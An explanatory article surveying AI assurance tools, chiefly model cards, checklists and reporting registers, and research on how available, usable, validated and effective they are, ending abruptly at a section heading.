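# Model cards, checklists and reporting mechanisms as tools of AI assurance, and how their availability and usability are judged

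## What counts as an AI assurance tool, and what makes one available or usable

AI assurance means checking that an AI system has the properties people claim for it, and giving others grounds to believe the result. *An Overview of AI Assurance for Transportation* (2024), a US Department of Transportation white paper, defines it as the "techniques, activities, and processes" used to evaluate AI systems and their components, and to make sure they have the expected properties, throughout their lifecycle. These properties may concern performance, safety or security.

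The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating its risks and effects, and communicating the findings to the people who need them. Developers can assure their own systems, organisations that deploy AI can assure the systems they buy, and independent firms sell assurance as a service. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the number of companies in the British market at more than 524.

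Much of AI assurance relies on documents and forms. A developer writes a card that describes a model, a project team goes through a checklist before launch, or a company files a report after a failure. Researchers, companies and governments have published hundreds of these tools. Publishing a tool does not guarantee that the right people can get it, understand it or make different decisions because of it.

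### Assurance and audit

In business accounting, an audit checks a company's statements and records against the activities they describe. Assurance also covers how the company produces those records, so the assurer gathers feedback from employees, observes how the organisation behaves and examines its quality controls. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI on three points. An audit looks at outcomes, and assurance also looks at the process that led to them. Audits mostly happen after deployment, while assurance runs throughout the lifecycle. An audit is more punitive because it establishes where a system breaks the applicable norms or rules, while assurance is more constructive because the assurers keep working with the people responsible to reduce the risks. The paper treats an audit as a major part of assurance.

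An auditor of a model that scores loan applications might test a year of its decisions to see whether it turned down creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. An assurance team would want that result too, but it would also ask, well before launch, who chose the training data and why, and later check whether anyone had fixed the problems.

Many authors use "audit" for all of this, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Raji and colleagues framed audits in 2020 as end-to-end evaluations across the lifecycle, and Birhane and colleagues write of "ecosystem audits" that include the processes of design and deployment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify the safety and security claims of leading AI companies "throughout development and deployment" and evaluate company practices as well as systems. Such audits meet two of Kim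 and colleagues' conditions for assurance, because they cover process and begin before the product is finished. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, finds "audit" used even more loosely, for technical tests of inputs and outputs, compliance checks, inspections by regulators, and broad social assessments that resemble impact assessments.

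The contrast between punitive and constructive is the weakest of the distinctions because it rests largely on connotation. Kim and colleagues say they chose "assurance" to suggest something proactive and possibly voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help the audited companies too, by finding faults before they turn into costly incidents. The narrow sense of "audit" is an examination of a system against set criteria, usually after its developers have built it. This sense is still worth keeping because it names a task with a definite end. The UK government uses the word this way when it lists bias audits and compliance audits as assurance techniques, alongside risk assessments, impact assessments and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement).

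### Tools, principles and frameworks

To decide what to include in their review of more than 220 published tools, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, distinguish tools from frameworks. They define a framework as a conceptual structure that sets out principles and high-level strategy, covering what an organisation should aim at and why, and a tool as a practical instrument, technique or process that puts some part of a framework into effect. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, place tools between principles too abstract for practitioners to apply and mathematical formulas, such as fairness metrics, that take considerable technical expertise to use.

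Both groups write about "responsible AI tools", a term that also covers design aids. An assurance tool is an instrument, such as a template, question set or reporting form, that someone can apply to a particular AI system. Kuehnert and colleagues' inclusion criteria provide a workable test. They required an explicit method, such as code, a questionnaire or a detailed guide, and some indication of who should use it or when. They excluded advice as general as "organizations should consider fairness".

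A model card is a structured document that describes a trained model's intended use, data, test results and limits. Mitchell and colleagues introduced the format in 2019. The developer fills it in, and the typical reader is someone further down the supply chain who is deciding whether the model suits what they want to build. In practice, model cards tend to be written for technical readers. Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues (2024), in *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 39 publications that propose documentation templates for data, models or systems, and found that developers made up 61% of the intended audience and end users 11%. AI labs also publish system cards, longer documents that accompany a release and report tests and safeguards for the model as deployed.

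A checklist is a fixed list of questions or actions that a team completes at set points in a project. Engineers, pilots and surgeons used them long before AI developers did. The team, and then whoever approves the next step, uses the completed checklist to decide whether to go ahead or stop and fix something. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a checklist can confirm that people have carried out the required steps, or can start a discussion of risks. It also finds that AI checklists so far offer little detail on how to assess, weigh or reduce the risks they list, so a team needs another method to do that.

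A reporting mechanism is a defined channel for sending test results, audits or incident reports to a regulator, the public or another party. One example is a public register, where a government body lists the algorithms it uses and the risks it has found. Residents, journalists and campaigners can read the entries and decide whether to question a particular use. Cities including Amsterdam and Helsinki have tried registers, and the UK has trialled a standard form for public bodies. Incident reporting has a narrower audience. A company tells a regulator about a failure, and the regulator decides whether to investigate, warn others or intervene.

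### Cases at the boundary

One of the UK's principles for AI is that systems should not discriminate unfairly against individuals. Nobody can apply this principle directly to a loan model, because it doesn't specify who should act, what steps to take or what threshold to use. A list of ethical principles is therefore not a tool, though a tool can be based on one. In their review, Kuehnert and colleagues give the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI as an example of guidance that is too general. They do count as a tool the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a set of prompts written by the Commission's expert group that a team can answer on paper or online.

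A bare benchmark table is specific, but a reader can do little with it. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. The number is actually accuracy on the advanced part of one test in that family, MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting that another tester would need to repeat the run. A benchmark, which is a set of questions with a scoring rule, is a measuring tool, and the table is its output. The table starts to serve assurance once someone adds the settings, names the tester and explains what the score means for a given use.

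Code libraries for fairness count as tools. Kuehnert and colleagues include AI Fairness 360, a package of algorithms for reducing bias in data and models, and Berman and colleagues include software for fairness tests in their definition. A fairness formula printed in a journal would not count, since a developer would first have to turn it into something usable. A library mostly helps with measurement, so someone must still choose which definition of fairness fits the case and pass the result on. A model that satisfies one technical definition in testing may still treat people unfairly in use. The term "tool" also does not imply quality. The UK government's 2025 roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report which suggests that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could lead to harm.

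A lab's safety framework is the hardest case to classify. In it, a developer of advanced AI sets out the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will require. The document consists mostly of goals, thresholds and commitments, which makes it a framework in the sense above. A test protocol for one named ability would be a tool, and so would the form on which staff record whether a model has crossed a threshold. Titles are a poor guide to this distinction. For example, Kuehnert and colleagues count the US Government Accountability Office's *Accountability Framework* as a tool because it contains questions and procedures that an auditor can follow.

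### The nine stages of the lifecycle

Tools also differ in which parts of a system's life they cover. Kuehnert and colleagues divide that life into nine stages. The right-hand column below illustrates each stage with an invented case in which a software vendor develops a loan-scoring model and a bank considers using it.

| Stage | What happens | A question in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | Early study of the problem, the requirements and whether AI would improve on present practice | Would a model judge applicants better than loan officers do now? |
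| Problem formulation | Translation of those needs into technical choices | Should the model predict default within two years, or any late payment? |
| Data collection | Selection or compilation of data, with choices about sampling, labels and links | Which past loans go in, given that rejected applicants never had the chance to repay? |
| Data processing | Cleaning and standardising the data and constructing the model's inputs | What should stand in for a missing income? |
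| Statistical modelling | Choice of model type, fitting method and selection criteria | Is a more accurate model worth having if it is harder to explain? |
| Testing | Checks that the system runs correctly and copes with varied inputs | Does the software return a score for someone with no credit history? |
| Validation | Judgement of whether accuracy, fairness and other measures meet the bar for deployment | Are the scores good enough for young applicants? |
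| Deployment | Placing the model in a larger decision system | Does a low score reject the applicant or send the file to an officer? |
| Monitoring | Recording the model's behaviour over time and responding to it | Have default rates drifted since launch? |

The boundaries between stages are less clear in real projects. Developers often help to formulate the problem, deployment and monitoring overlap, and Kim and colleagues merge testing with validation, leaving eight stages. The white paper *An Overview of AI Assurance for Transportation* makes a coarser division between design time and operation time, on the grounds that checks during design cannot deal with every fault and uncertainty that arises in use.

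People can also read a tool at a different stage from the one it addresses. A model card mainly documents statistical modelling, but people may consult it long after deployment. When Kuehnert and colleagues sort tools by the stage they address, most published tools fall in the middle stages, and few address the decision whether to build a system at all.

### Five questions to ask of a tool

Five questions, taken in order, separate a tool that exists from one that does some good.

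1. *Does it exist?* Someone has published the template, or completed a copy for the system at hand.
2. *Can its intended reader obtain it?* Existence and access together make up availability.
3. *Has its author filled it in?* Completeness is how many of the required items a document fills in, and in what detail.
4. *Can the reader act on it?* Usability is how easily the intended users can apply a tool or act on a document.
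5. *Does using it change anything?* Effectiveness is how far using the tool causes the benefit claimed for it, such as finding faults or changing a decision.

The vendor of the hypothetical loan model has written a model card, so the answer to the opening question is yes. The card is meant for the bank's credit-risk officer, who must decide whether to use the model for applicants under 25.

The card is in the vendor's internal files, where its engineers can read it but the officer, who has only a sales brochure, cannot. Access always depends on who is asking, and some limits are deliberate. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, would give full audit reports to boards, executives and some regulators, and let outsiders see a summary or redacted version. No such reason applies in the loan case, and the vendor sends the card when the officer asks.

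The vendor has completed 12 of the card's 14 headings, or 86%. The two left blank, "results by age group" and "known limitations", are the ones the officer needs. Counting completed headings or words would therefore overstate how useful the card is to the officer. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face, found a similar problem with length. A keyword check found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 sampled cards, but the study's measure of card length could not distinguish such cards from ones that were merely long.

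The vendor now fills the gaps, reporting under "results by age group" that the model's AUC is 0.81 overall and 0.70 for applicants under 25. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen good borrower a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An engineer would see at once that the model performs worse for younger applicants, but the officer, who has to set a lending policy, cannot tell from these figures how many people the bank would wrongly refuse. Interviewees in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) had the same difficulty with the standard format. One called it "fantastic for an engineer" but was unsure what that engineer's client would need.

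The vendor therefore rewrites the entry to state that, at the bank's chosen cut-off, among applicants who would have repaid, the model turns down 22 of every 100 under 25 and 12 of every 100 older ones. The officer can now use these figures to weigh a policy.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes an experiment that measured the difference in usability between a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI use and a long report. The 235 participants were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. They worked faster with the card and produced better work. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire with a maximum score of 100, developers gave the card 67 and the report 59, while compliance experts gave the card 69 and the report 58. However, some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions.

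Suppose, finally, that the readable card arrived in May, after the bank had signed its contract in March. The officer understands the card and files it, and the bank scores every applicant as planned. The first four answers are still yes, but the last is no because the card didn't change what the bank did. Evaluations of tools rarely ask that last question. Berman and colleagues analysed 37 publications that evaluate 27 tools and found that most asked about usability, usually in small, qualitative laboratory studies. They repeat a warning by the design researchers Greenberg and Buxton that a tool can be "usable but useless".

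If the officer read the card and then sent all low-scoring young applicants to a human reviewer, that would not prove the card was effective, because the bank might have done so anyway. Showing that the card caused the change requires a comparison with similar decisions made without it. Kim and colleagues think a true assessment of their own assurance process would need a randomised study that follows organisations over time.

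One experiment has tested whether model cards affect what people do. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared them with similar models they left unchanged. Average weekly downloads of the documented models rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. This is decent evidence that cards affect behavior, but much weaker evidence that they lead to better choices, since an accurate card for an unsuitable model should drive some users away.

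The order of the questions is a guide for inspection and has exceptions. A card with blanks may help a reader whose concerns fall under the completed headings, and Reuel and colleagues designed their evaluation cards to be useful even when partly filled. A card can also have an effect before any outsider reads it. While writing up the results by age group, the vendor's engineer might notice the gap between 0.81 and 0.70 for the first time and retrain the model before the bank asks for the document.

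## Where 226 published tools fall in the lifecycle, and how many were tested

Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University sorted 226 published tools by the lifecycle stage and role that each one addresses. They found evidence that the creators of 82 tools (36.3%) had tested them in some way.

### From 1,313 papers to 226 tools

The researchers started with a few search terms, such as "responsible" and "governance", and used the first results to find related ones, including "assurance" and "auditing". They combined these into phrases and ran each search once for artificial intelligence and once for machine learning. For every phrase, they took the top 100 papers from Google Scholar and the top 100 from Scopus, a database of academic publications. After they removed duplicates, 1,313 papers remained. A search for "AI auditing" also finds papers about using AI to audit company accounts,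 and removing papers like these left 416. Five of the papers were reviews of tools, so the researchers also went through the tools in those.

The review's inclusion criteria left a final set of 226 tools. They excluded general advice, tools available only on request, tools for a single type of model or a single organisation, and anything meant for governments or policymakers. A form designed for a regulator's own staff would therefore be excluded, so the review is a better guide to cards and checklists than to reporting mechanisms.

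The researchers placed each tool in a matrix of nine stages and six roles, and one tool could occupy several cells. The roles are:

- leaders, who set an organisation's goals
- designers, who turn those goals into a technical problem (this group includes product managers and compliance experts)
- developers, who prepare data and train models
- deployers, who test a model beyond its training and test data and fit it into existing systems (this group includes auditors)
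- end-users, who use the output in their work
- impacted communities, meaning people the system affects and those who speak for them

Two of the researchers independently labelled a small subset of the tools. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.883 for stages and 0.824 for roles, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers then divided up the remaining tools and labelled them individually, so these scores describe only the subset.

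### Most tested tools address the middle of a project

The table gives the percentage of tools that address each stage, out of the 82 with evidence of validation rather than the full 226. The counts are calculated from these percentages.

| Stage | Share of the 82 validated tools | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | 17.1% | 14 |
| Problem formulation | 32.9% | 27 |
| Data collection | 50.0% | 41 |
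| Data processing | 53.7% | 44 |
| Statistical modelling | 59.8% | 49 |
| Testing | 47.6% | 39 |
| Validation | 51.2% | 42 |
| Deployment | 23.2% | 19 |
| Monitoring | 26.8% | 22 |

Coverage of roles is even more uneven. Of the 82 tools, 78.0% address developers and 53.7% address designers, while 18.3% address leaders, 11.0% end-users and 9.8% impacted communities.

Some combinations of lifecycle stage and role have almost no validated tools. None helps end-users judge whether a system is worth building, and only one, Microsoft's Community Jury, helps impacted communities do so. At deployment, these two groups share a single validated tool, a guide to AI ethics written for energy systems. Several of the tools they do have are used only after launch. One lets people detect whether someone used their writing to train a model, and another is a browser extension that tells them who may be targeting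 them with political advertising. As Kuehnert and colleagues point out, by the time such a tool detects a problem, the harm has already happened.

Only three of the 82 tools address both the first stage of the lifecycle, the value proposition, and the last, monitoring. Two of these, the US Government Accountability Office's *Accountability Framework* and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, cover all nine stages.

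Basing the percentages on the 82 tools may exaggerate the technical slant. Technical tools are probably more likely to have some evidence behind them, because a developer can test a code library in an afternoon, whereas a process for executives takes months to try out. When the researchers mapped all 226 tools, the most common pairings were still developers with data collection or modelling, and designers with problem formulation. The slant is therefore probably real, but the percentages for the whole field could differ from those in the table.

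### The stage a tool addresses and the stage at which people use it

Kuehnert and colleagues classify a tool by the stage of work it covers, so they put a model card under the vendor's modelling work even though the bank reads it just before deployment. An earlier review by Ayling and Chapman instead recorded when people should use each of 39 tools.

The low figure for deployment therefore means that few tools deal with the decisions a bank must make when it is about to launch a model, such as how to respond to a low score. It doesn't mean that the bank has only 19 validated tools to consult.

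Even with this rule, deciding which stage a tool addresses takes judgement. In their text, Kuehnert and colleagues give model cards as an example of a tool that addresses statistical modelling, but their table of example tools lists model cards under problem formulation, data processing and validation, not statistical modelling. The full list in their appendix puts model cards under six stages, from problem formulation to validation.

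Each of these labels is defensible. A card describes the intended use, which belongs to problem formulation, and reports test results, which bear on validation. But the labels depend on how broadly the labeller reads the document. The 82 tools have 297 stage labels, or about 3.6 each, so a stricter reading would lower many of the shares. It would probably still leave more tools for statistical modelling (49) than for value proposition (14), but the difference between testing (39) and validation (42) is too small to rely on.

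The role labels have a similar problem. The appendix lists model cards for leaders, developers, end-users and impacted communities, but not for deployers. Deployers are among the most obvious readers of a card, because they include the people who check whether someone else's model will work in their own organisation. A bank employee who searched the matrix for deployer tools would miss model cards. High agreement between two labellers doesn't rule out this kind of gap, because both worked from the same definitions.

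### What counted as validation

The figure of 36.3% is correct, but the researchers also report that 151 tools, or 63.7% of the total, had no validation. The 151 is almost certainly a mistake, because subtracting 82 from 226 leaves 144, which is 63.7% of the total, while 151 would be 66.8%.

Kuehnert and colleagues counted a tool among the 82 if it had been piloted in a real organisation or was supported by experimental results or tests of code. They also accepted hypothetical case studies, in which the creators show how their tool would work on an example. Model cards qualified this way, with two such examples.

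A hypothetical case study shows that a template's designers can fill it in. It doesn't measure usability, because no intended users take part, or effectiveness, because no real decision depends on the result. The researchers make much the same criticism but don't report how many of the 82 tools relied on hypothetical cases alone. The share of tools whose creators tried them with real users is therefore lower than 36.3%, by an unknown amount.

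However, the researchers looked for evidence only in each tool's own documentation, so they did not count studies that other people published later. Some of these later studies are more informative than the original examples. The review cites 2024 research by Kawakami and colleagues on how people in law and civil society see documents such as model cards. The research found that the emphasis on accuracy in model cards can lead readers to overlook other harms that matter more to the communities affected. This is a serious criticism because the creators of model cards named those communities among the intended readers.

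Kuehnert and colleagues justify leaving out later studies on the grounds that a busy organisation probably won't search for further evidence if the tool's own documentation has none. They recommend that creators test their tools with several kinds of users, keep checking them as AI development changes, and publish the results with the tool. They acknowledge that this seldom happens, because testing costs money and creators who are experts or who consulted widely may feel they have already done enough.

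### A toolkit organised by stage

The review includes the US Defense Department's Responsible AI Toolkit, which Kuehnert and colleagues cite because it assigns tasks to particular roles. It is not on their list of validated tools. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the toolkit on November 14, 2023, in *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), as part of a strategy to put the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI into practice.

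The toolkit is a website where a project team works through questions in order. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities throughout the Product Life Cycle* begins with "intake", where the team reviews lessons from earlier projects, works out which laws apply, defines the use and decides whether to continue. The decision whether to continue belongs to the value proposition stage. The team then moves to ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, and eventually integration and deployment.

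The process centres on "statements of concern", short factual statements that each identify a risk. The team writes them early, uses them to plan what to do about each risk, and returns to them as the project develops. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* describes a matrix that shows who is responsible for each question, who is accountable, and who should support the work, give advice or be kept informed. This means a program manager doesn't have to answer every question or find the right expert. The toolkit also links to more than 70 other tools, most of them open source, though CDAO warns that their inclusion is not an endorsement.

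A team buying software that predicts when army trucks will break down might write a statement of concern during ideation that the model may miss faults in desert conditions. During assessment, the team must find out how the vendor collected its data and whether any groups are underrepresented. It might discover that nearly all the trucks in the data came from bases with mild climates. The team must also work out how it will detect failures and whether it can withdraw the system.

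The vendor's model card should record this gap. In the development and acquisition stage of CDAO's *RAI Toolkit*, the team has to state whether it and the vendor have budgeted for creating and updating cards, and whether the cards are up to date. It must also consider whether people with different roles and levels of technical knowledge can obtain and understand them. The cards are updated again at the end of the stage. During integration and deployment, CDAO has the team test the system in working conditions, train its users and set up a process for reporting incidents, then update the cards again as needed. The truck team could then replace its warning about deserts with results from desert bases.

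This is a good way to treat a model card, since a card written once, when training ends, cannot include what people learn afterwards. The toolkit also makes questions about availability and usability part of the team's routine. Its main weakness is that the team assesses itself and can answer that mechanics will understand the card without showing it to any of them. The early toolkit also left teams to find their own format, as the executive summary lists card templates among the things the office still planned to add.

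It is unclear whether teams have benefited from any of this. A budget document reproduced by HigherGov, a site that tracks government spending, includes a goal of completing several pilots and validation exercises for the toolkit in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. These are the right kind of tests, but the document doesn't report any results.

### The toolkit's present status

After the toolkit's launch, the office added a version for generative AI in December 2024, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). In the slides *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, Johnson (2025), the department's chief of responsible AI, showed filters by role and a short version with only the most essential questions. Johnson also described a portal where teams could share tools and completed documents.

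By May 2025, CDAO was calling the toolkit the "Reliable" AI Toolkit on its home page, though "Responsible" still appeared on a product page in February 2026. By August 2026, CDAO had renamed it the "AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit" on that product page. CDAO still described it there as a way to align projects with the department's ethical principles, but had removed a phrase about identifying "ethical considerations" and a description of the toolkit as a "minimum viable product", meaning an early version with only the basic features.

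The toolkit was still available in August 2026, but it might have been hard to find through the office's main website because its page on AI assurance contained only the words "Coming Soon" that month.

On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the whole office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that existing programs will continue without interruption and that public resources will move to a new website. It names two of the office's programs, but not the toolkit. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the redesigned website listed only two officials and no longer gave basic details about the office's priorities and structure. The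 promise of continuity presumably covers the toolkit, but the department has not publicly confirmed this.

### Listing tools and examining them

Someone who doesn't know which tool to use might start with a catalogue. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of the largest, the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI. Its entry for model cards, OECD's *Model Cards*, summarises and links to the original paper and explains how groups from policymakers to software developers might benefit. It includes one use case, from April 2023, about reporting carbon emissions on cards for open-source models, and readers can submit others. The OECD says it has not vetted or endorsed the tools it lists.

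The catalogue makes tools easier to find, but its entry on model cards contains little information about whether they work. It describes the benefits their creators hoped for.

In *Risky Analysis*, a report for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) examined what tools recommend. They reviewed more than 30 tools and related items, mostly from governments and international bodies, and found that 18 fully met their definition of an AI governance tool. Seven of these 18 (38.9%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that other researchers had criticised.

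One of the methods is the four-fifths rule, which US agencies use as a first check for discrimination in hiring. If an employer hires 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold and may indicate discrimination. Under the official guidelines, smaller gaps can also be discriminatory and larger ones sometimes are not. Programmers have nevertheless built the threshold into general fairness software, which people use outside hiring and outside the United States.

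Among applicants who would have repaid, the loan model approves 78 of every 100 under 25 and 88 of every 100 older ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.89, so a developer who borrowed the four-fifths rule would pass the model, even though it rejects creditworthy young applicants almost twice as often as older ones.

The other two methods, SHAP and LIME, explain a model's predictions. SHAP gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered a particular prediction. In a model of Californian house prices, for example, the age of nearby houses might contribute −0.22 and local income +0.92. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP could not accurately describe what its values meant. LIME creates random variations on a single case and fits a simple model to the results. Because the variations are random, running LIME again on the same case can produce a different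 explanation.

The seven tools use these methods in quite different ways:

| Publisher and tool | What Kaye and Dixon found | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's procurement agency, terms for buying AI | LIME | A possible way to explain a model |
| Inter-American Development Bank, fAIr LAC in a box | Shapley values, the basis of SHAP | A detailed section in a workbook |
| India's NITI Aayog, approach document for responsible AI | SHAP, LIME | A mention in a discussion of explainability |
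| Monetary Authority of Singapore, Veritas | Four-fifths rule, Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME | References to common methods, with a warning that explanation methods may introduce bias |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, AI Verify | AI Fairness 360, SHAP | Components of the software |
| US Government Accountability Office, *Accountability Framework* | AI Fairness 360 | An example of guidance to consider |
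| OECD, Catalogue of Tools and Metrics | Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME and others | 15 entries in the catalogue |

Aequitas is a software package for measuring bias. Kaye and Dixon included it and AI Fairness 360 because parts of both rely on the 80% threshold.

The strength of the evidence varies widely between rows. AI Verify runs SHAP in its software, so its users are directly exposed to the method's weaknesses. The case against the *Accountability Framework* is much weaker. The framework mentions AI Fairness 360, which contains several methods, and the documentation for one of them cites research based on the four-fifths rule. The OECD catalogue counts as one tool in the total, however many of its entries are affected. The appendix to *Risky Analysis* lists 15, while the main findings give the number as "at least 12".

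This is the source of the 38% figure that the UK government's 2025 roadmap applied to AI governance tools in general, which goes further than the evidence allows. Kaye and Dixon's sample was small and not random. It also covered a broader range of documents than the Carnegie Mellon review. For example, World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tools & Features Comparison* includes the US *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which is closer to a set of principles. A tool could also be counted among the seven just for mentioning a method. The finding supports the narrower conclusion that official publishers sometimes pass on methods without explaining their limits.

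Kaye and Dixon propose that catalogues state where a tool is suitable, whether it does what it is supposed to do, and who paid for it. This would help because the Carnegie Mellon count does not measure whether a tool suits a particular use. Kuehnert and colleagues list both Aequitas and AI Fairness 360 as validated. Testing the code can show that a package calculates a ratio correctly, but someone still has to decide whether 80% is a sensible threshold for a loan.

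## Model cards on Hugging Face

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish results such as the size of the gap between age groups in a loan model with the models they release. A bank needs to know the size of that gap before it decides how large a gap it will accept. The nine authors, most of them at Google, presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They intended the card to be a one- or two-page record that a buyer, a regulator or a person affected by the model could consult.

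Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, later adopted the model card format. It hosted more than 2.9 million public models in 2026, and developers can upload a model there without writing a card. Researchers can therefore study whether and how developers use a documentation template when it is optional.

### The nine sections

The right-hand column of this table shows what Mitchell and colleagues wrote for one of their two examples, a model that detects smiles in photographs.

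| Section | What the developer records | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses to avoid | Fun applications such as cartoon smiles; not for detecting emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Gender and age; no labels for skin type |
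| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates, at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Test data, reasons for choosing it, any processing | Test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least the mix of groups | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
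| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them | Faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, missing groups, further tests | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories |

The intended use section also lists things people might plausibly try with the model but shouldn't. Mitchell and colleagues took this idea from warning labels on food and toys. Their smile detector, for example, is unsuitable for judging emotions because the people who labelled the photos went by appearance and couldn't know how anyone felt.

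The developer uses the factors section to list what is likely to affect performance, such as skin type, camera or lighting, and to state which of these the tests covered. If the two lists differ, the developer explains why. For example, skin type probably matters for a smile detector, but the CelebA dataset has no labels for it. The card shows this gap to readers who might otherwise assume that skin type had been tested.

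Developers must judge which mistakes matter when they write the metrics section. The operators of a surveillance system may care most about the people it misses, while the people under surveillance care more about false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all the main error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritised.

### Why cards break results down by group

A single accuracy figure can hide a serious failure. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later research with colleagues documented disproportionate errors for darker-skinned women. People discovered these faults only after companies had deployed the models. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to test for such faults before release. They compared such testing to clinical trials, for which the US Food and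 Drug Administration has required results by age, race and gender since 1998.

Checking one characteristic at a time can hide errors that affect particular combinations of characteristics. Suppose a developer tests a smile detector on 100 photos each of older men, younger men, older women and younger women. It gets 18 wrong for older men and 18 for younger women, but only 2 for each of the other groups. The error rate is then 10% for men, for women, for older people and for younger people, and the difference shows up only in the combined results, which the paper calls "intersectional". The paper also cites a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired women and hired Black people, but the women it hired as secretaries were white and the Black people it hired for its factories were men.

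The real smile detector had this kind of weakness, since its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Splitting the data leaves fewer examples in each group, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving confidence intervals with the results.

The second example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The original version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth version did better after work to reduce bias. A card for the original would have misled users of the fifth, so developers need to update the card with every release.

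Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy and usefulness depend on its author's integrity. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading ones, and they recommended using cards alongside outside audits and adversarial testing.

### How the card became a README file

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder of files with a public page. The model card is the file named README.md, and the site displays its text on that page. The file can begin with a header in YAML, a simple format of labels and values that software can read. The header may list the licence, task, datasets and software library. The developer can write anything below it.

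Hugging Face provides a model card template, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the template's sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional. A developer can delete them, leave them blank or upload no README at all.

Developers benefit more immediately from filling in the header than from filling in the limitations section. A task label helps users find the model in a search, and a library label helps their software load it. Leaving the limitations section empty doesn't inconvenience the developer in these ways, but it may cause users considerable trouble.

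### What the cards contained in 2022

*What's documented in AI?* reports that 32,111 of the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face had a card on October 1, 2022. These counts work out to 42.8%, not the 44.2% given in the paper's text. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | The 100 cards with the most downloads |
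|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These percentages are of models that had cards. Only about 7% of all models on the site had a limitations section.

Developers already have their training settings, but they have to run tests to write an evaluation section. In Hugging Face's own user research, people found the sections on uses and limitations the hardest to write. The imbalance was also growing, with the share of cards that had a training section rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections fell.

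Because a keyword match shows only that a section exists, the researchers grouped the sentences in four of the sections by topic. They found performance results in 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or roughly 4% of all cards. Those results tended to be averages over a whole test set, the practice Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to change.

Even long model cards often omit intersectional results. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) selected 48 popular models whose cards had at least 1,000 words of description and sorted the contents under the original model card headings. They found no intersectional results in 44 of the 48 cards.

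### What happened when researchers added cards

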